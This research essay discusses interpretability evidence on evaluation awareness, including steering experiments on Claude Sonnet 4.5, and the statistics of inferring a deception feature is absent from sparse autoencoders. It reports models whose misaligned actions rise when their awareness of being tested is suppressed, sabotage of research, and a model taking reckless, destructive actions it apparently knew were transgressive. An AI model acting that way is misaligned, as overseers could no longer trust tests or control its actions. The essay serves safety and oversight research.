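The researchers chose 14 directions that might support this awareness. Ten were SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between activations on contrasting prompts, such as one stating that a scenario was fictional and one stating that it was real. The researchers then inhibited each direction by steering the model against it at every token.

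The table shows results for three tests that give a model a chance to misbehave. It includes Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, for comparison.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions being tested | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4.5 | Misaligned actions with a direction inhibited | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to misbehave unseen (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
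| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the 100 prompts, inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention being tested less often, but inhibiting only some of them led to misaligned actions. Ten random SAE latents of the same strength served as controls. Inhibiting them reduced the mentions less and never produced a misaligned action, so disruption alone probably doesn't explain the result. The evidence from the sabotage test is much weaker, because the increase was only one or a few prompts out of 50.

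These experiments varied the method by taking directions from both SAEs and contrasting prompts. But the two sources weren't fully independent, because the researchers had picked some of the SAE latents whose atoms pointed in similar directions to the prompt-based vectors. They also repeated the tests on an earlier version of the model, which was more sensitive to inhibition, but they didn't vary the SAE's seed.

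The steering results don't show that the latents drive the model's normal behaviour. To check whether they do, the researchers sampled 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier version. When the model hadn't mentioned being tested, the latents were only slightly better than chance at predicting whether it would behave well. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some directions combined evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, in which case inhibiting them would have weakened both. They think evaluation awareness has many dimensions, and none of their ten latents is labelled simply as "being evaluated".

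Later system cards rely on broader readings of a model's internal state. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This is a claim about decoding, so "aware" should mean only what the measurements support. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used a method that translates activations into text to find cases of evaluation awareness that the model hadn't mentioned. They then checked these cases with independent methods, which provides stronger support than using the same method again.

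For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected evaluation awareness to a specific choice by the model. 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the model's card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour.

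The objection is reasonable, since a judge who connects a reading to a choice hasn't shown that the choice would change without it. Inhibition experiments like those on Sonnet 4.5 are closer to what cheema asks for. Repeating the scoring with other tools and another judge would show how much the 43 percent depends on the original tools and judge.

### How many empty runs show that a feature is absent?

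Now suppose that researchers search an SAE for a deception latent and find none. If a feature that exists appears in each run independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n runs contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The last column of the table shows how much someone who initially gave the feature a 50 percent chance of existing should change that estimate after nine runs fail to find it.

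| Chance of appearing in each run | Chance of appearing at least once in nine runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Belief that it exists after nine empty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Over 99.99% | 3 | Under 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 9 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 37% | 59 | 39% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 299 | 48% |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough | 50% |

Researchers rarely know p for the feature they are looking for, but they can work out which values of p the empty runs make unlikely. A feature with p = 0.28 would be missing from all nine runs about 5 percent of the time. Nine empty runs are therefore good evidence only against features that would appear in more than about 28 percent of runs.

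The calculation also assumes that the researchers recognise the latent whenever it is there. If they notice it only half the time, a p of 0.3 becomes 0.15, and a 95 percent chance of finding it requires 19 runs instead of 9. They can easily miss a latent if they read only the most active ones. In one of the 2024 experiments, Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latent for California was among the five with the largest effect on the answer, but it was the 97th most active. More runs won't help if the search misses a latent for the same reason every time.

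Failing to find a feature in several SAEs is stronger evidence against it when the SAEs were trained independently. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed. Someone who finds no deception latent in ten of those SAEs has searched ten dictionaries, but not ten that started from independent seeds. Even runs with different seeds usually share their training data and design, so they can all miss the same feature.

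In the bottom row, p is zero because the method can't represent the feature. An SAE trained on one layer can miss a feature that the network spreads over several, and a linear probe can miss one that isn't linear. An SAE's training data may also lack examples of the feature. The text used for the 2024 SAEs contained none of the formatted conversations that Claude is fine-tuned on, and Anthropic's researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature.

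### Why 30 percent overlap doesn't mean a 30 percent chance

A published overlap figure, such as the 30 percent that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama, is not a reliable value for p, because the same average could arise in very different ways. If every latent had a 0.3 chance of reappearing in each run, 96 percent of them would have a match in at least one of nine further runs. If 30 percent of latents always reappeared and the rest never did, the share with a match would stay at 30 percent however many runs were added.

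Real SAEs are somewhere in between, as the recurrence rates measured by Gerasimov and colleagues show. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and fitted a curve to how the share of latents found in only one SAE changed as they added seeds. The best fit levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would still be found in only one SAE even after many more runs.

A latent can be important without being reproducible. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied five models whose activations vary much more along the first principal component than along any other direction. SAEs trained on these models with different seeds shared 47 to 63 percent of all their latents but only 5 to 11 percent of the 50 most important, probably because each SAE divided the dominant direction among a different set of latents.

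Removing that component before training and adding it back to the output afterwards raised the share for the top 50 to between 73 and 99.5 percent. This amounts to a single step of PCA deflation, and here it made the features found later more reproducible. The result also shows that the average can be misleading for the latents someone would most want to use.

Overlap figures are also a biased guide to what a feature's absence means, because they cover only latents that at least one run has found, and these tend to be the easy ones to find. Suppose a network has 1,000 easy features that each appear in 90 percent of runs and 9,000 hard ones that each appear in 5 percent. One run finds about 900 easy features and 450 hard ones. A second run finds about 810 of the same easy features and 22 or 23 of the same hard ones, so the overlap is 62 percent. But the average feature has a 13.5 percent chance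 of appearing in a run, and almost 99 percent of the features that the first run missed are hard ones. For a feature that nobody has found yet, p is probably far below the published overlap.

### What the three main positions imply

Paulo and Belrose regard the latents in an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not as a complete list of what the model uses. The persona study fits this view, since one SAE was enough to find a direction that predicted and controlled misalignment, and another SAE might have found a different but equally useful one. But a useful decomposition can't support a claim that the model lacks a feature. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and so verify that it would never lie, but a list that changes with the seed is a poor basis for such a guarantee.

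Song and colleagues treat agreement between runs as an essential test, partly because other researchers can't build on a latent they can't find again. They also point out that agreement matters more when outsiders can't inspect the data. Readers of system cards are in this position, because they can't see the model's activations or the SAE's training text. If a developer reported that a latent recurred in nine of ten runs, readers would at least know that it wasn't an accident of one random start.

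*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls identifiability a "bare minimum" for high-stakes uses such as oversight. This requirement is persuasive when someone relies on an individual latent, for example as an alarm. It is too strict for claims about decoding or the effect of an edit, because the *SALVE* experiment shows that an effect can be reproducible even when the latents aren't. Identifiability also doesn't guarantee correctness, since runs can agree on the same mixture of features.

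If networks contain atomic features, as Peng and colleagues argue, we could in principle conclude that a feature is absent. Their recovery principle implies that a common feature missing from a well-trained SAE probably doesn't exist. But nobody knows the principle's constant, so nobody can yet calculate how common a feature must be for the principle to apply. Internal signs of deception might also be too rare in ordinary text for the principle to cover them.

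The main disagreement is over whether a single run can have found something real. There is less room to disagree about whether a detector works on new examples, because researchers can test that directly.

### What a report of a feature should state

Barez and colleagues recommend publishing the stability of features across seeds alongside reconstruction error. An average for the whole SAE isn't enough for a safety claim, though, given how far the most important latents can fall below it. A report about a particular latent should state

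- whether the claim concerns decoding, one run, recurrence, behaviour or absence;
- the model, the layer, the SAE's design and size, and the text used to train it;
- how many latents the researchers searched, and which examples they used to choose this one;
- in how many independent runs it had a match, what counted as a match, and how often one would occur by chance;
- whether matching latents were active on the same inputs, and whether other methods or extraction orders led to the same direction or subspace;
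- which edits the researchers tried, at what strengths, and what happened with random directions and on tasks where they expected no effect;
- how well the latent predicts the model's behaviour without any edit.

Training a very large SAE several times may take too much compute, since the one for GPT-4o used 136 billion tokens. Researchers who train only one can still say so and check the result with smaller SAEs or a separate probe. If only a subspace recurs across SAEs, they should report its dimension rather than name an individual latent as the feature.

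A report that no feature was found should also give the number of independent runs and an estimate of how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. One way to estimate this is to train a copy of the model to deceive in a known way and run the same search on it. Suppose the search finds the planted feature in three of nine runs. The best estimate of p, the chance that a single run finds the feature, is then one third. If a feature in the original model were equally easy to find, all nine runs would miss it only 2.6 percent of the time. But three successes in nine are also compatible with a p as low as 0.075, and at that value all nine runs would miss the feature about half the time. A natural feature may also be harder to find than a planted one, because narrow training tends to produce an unusually prominent change.
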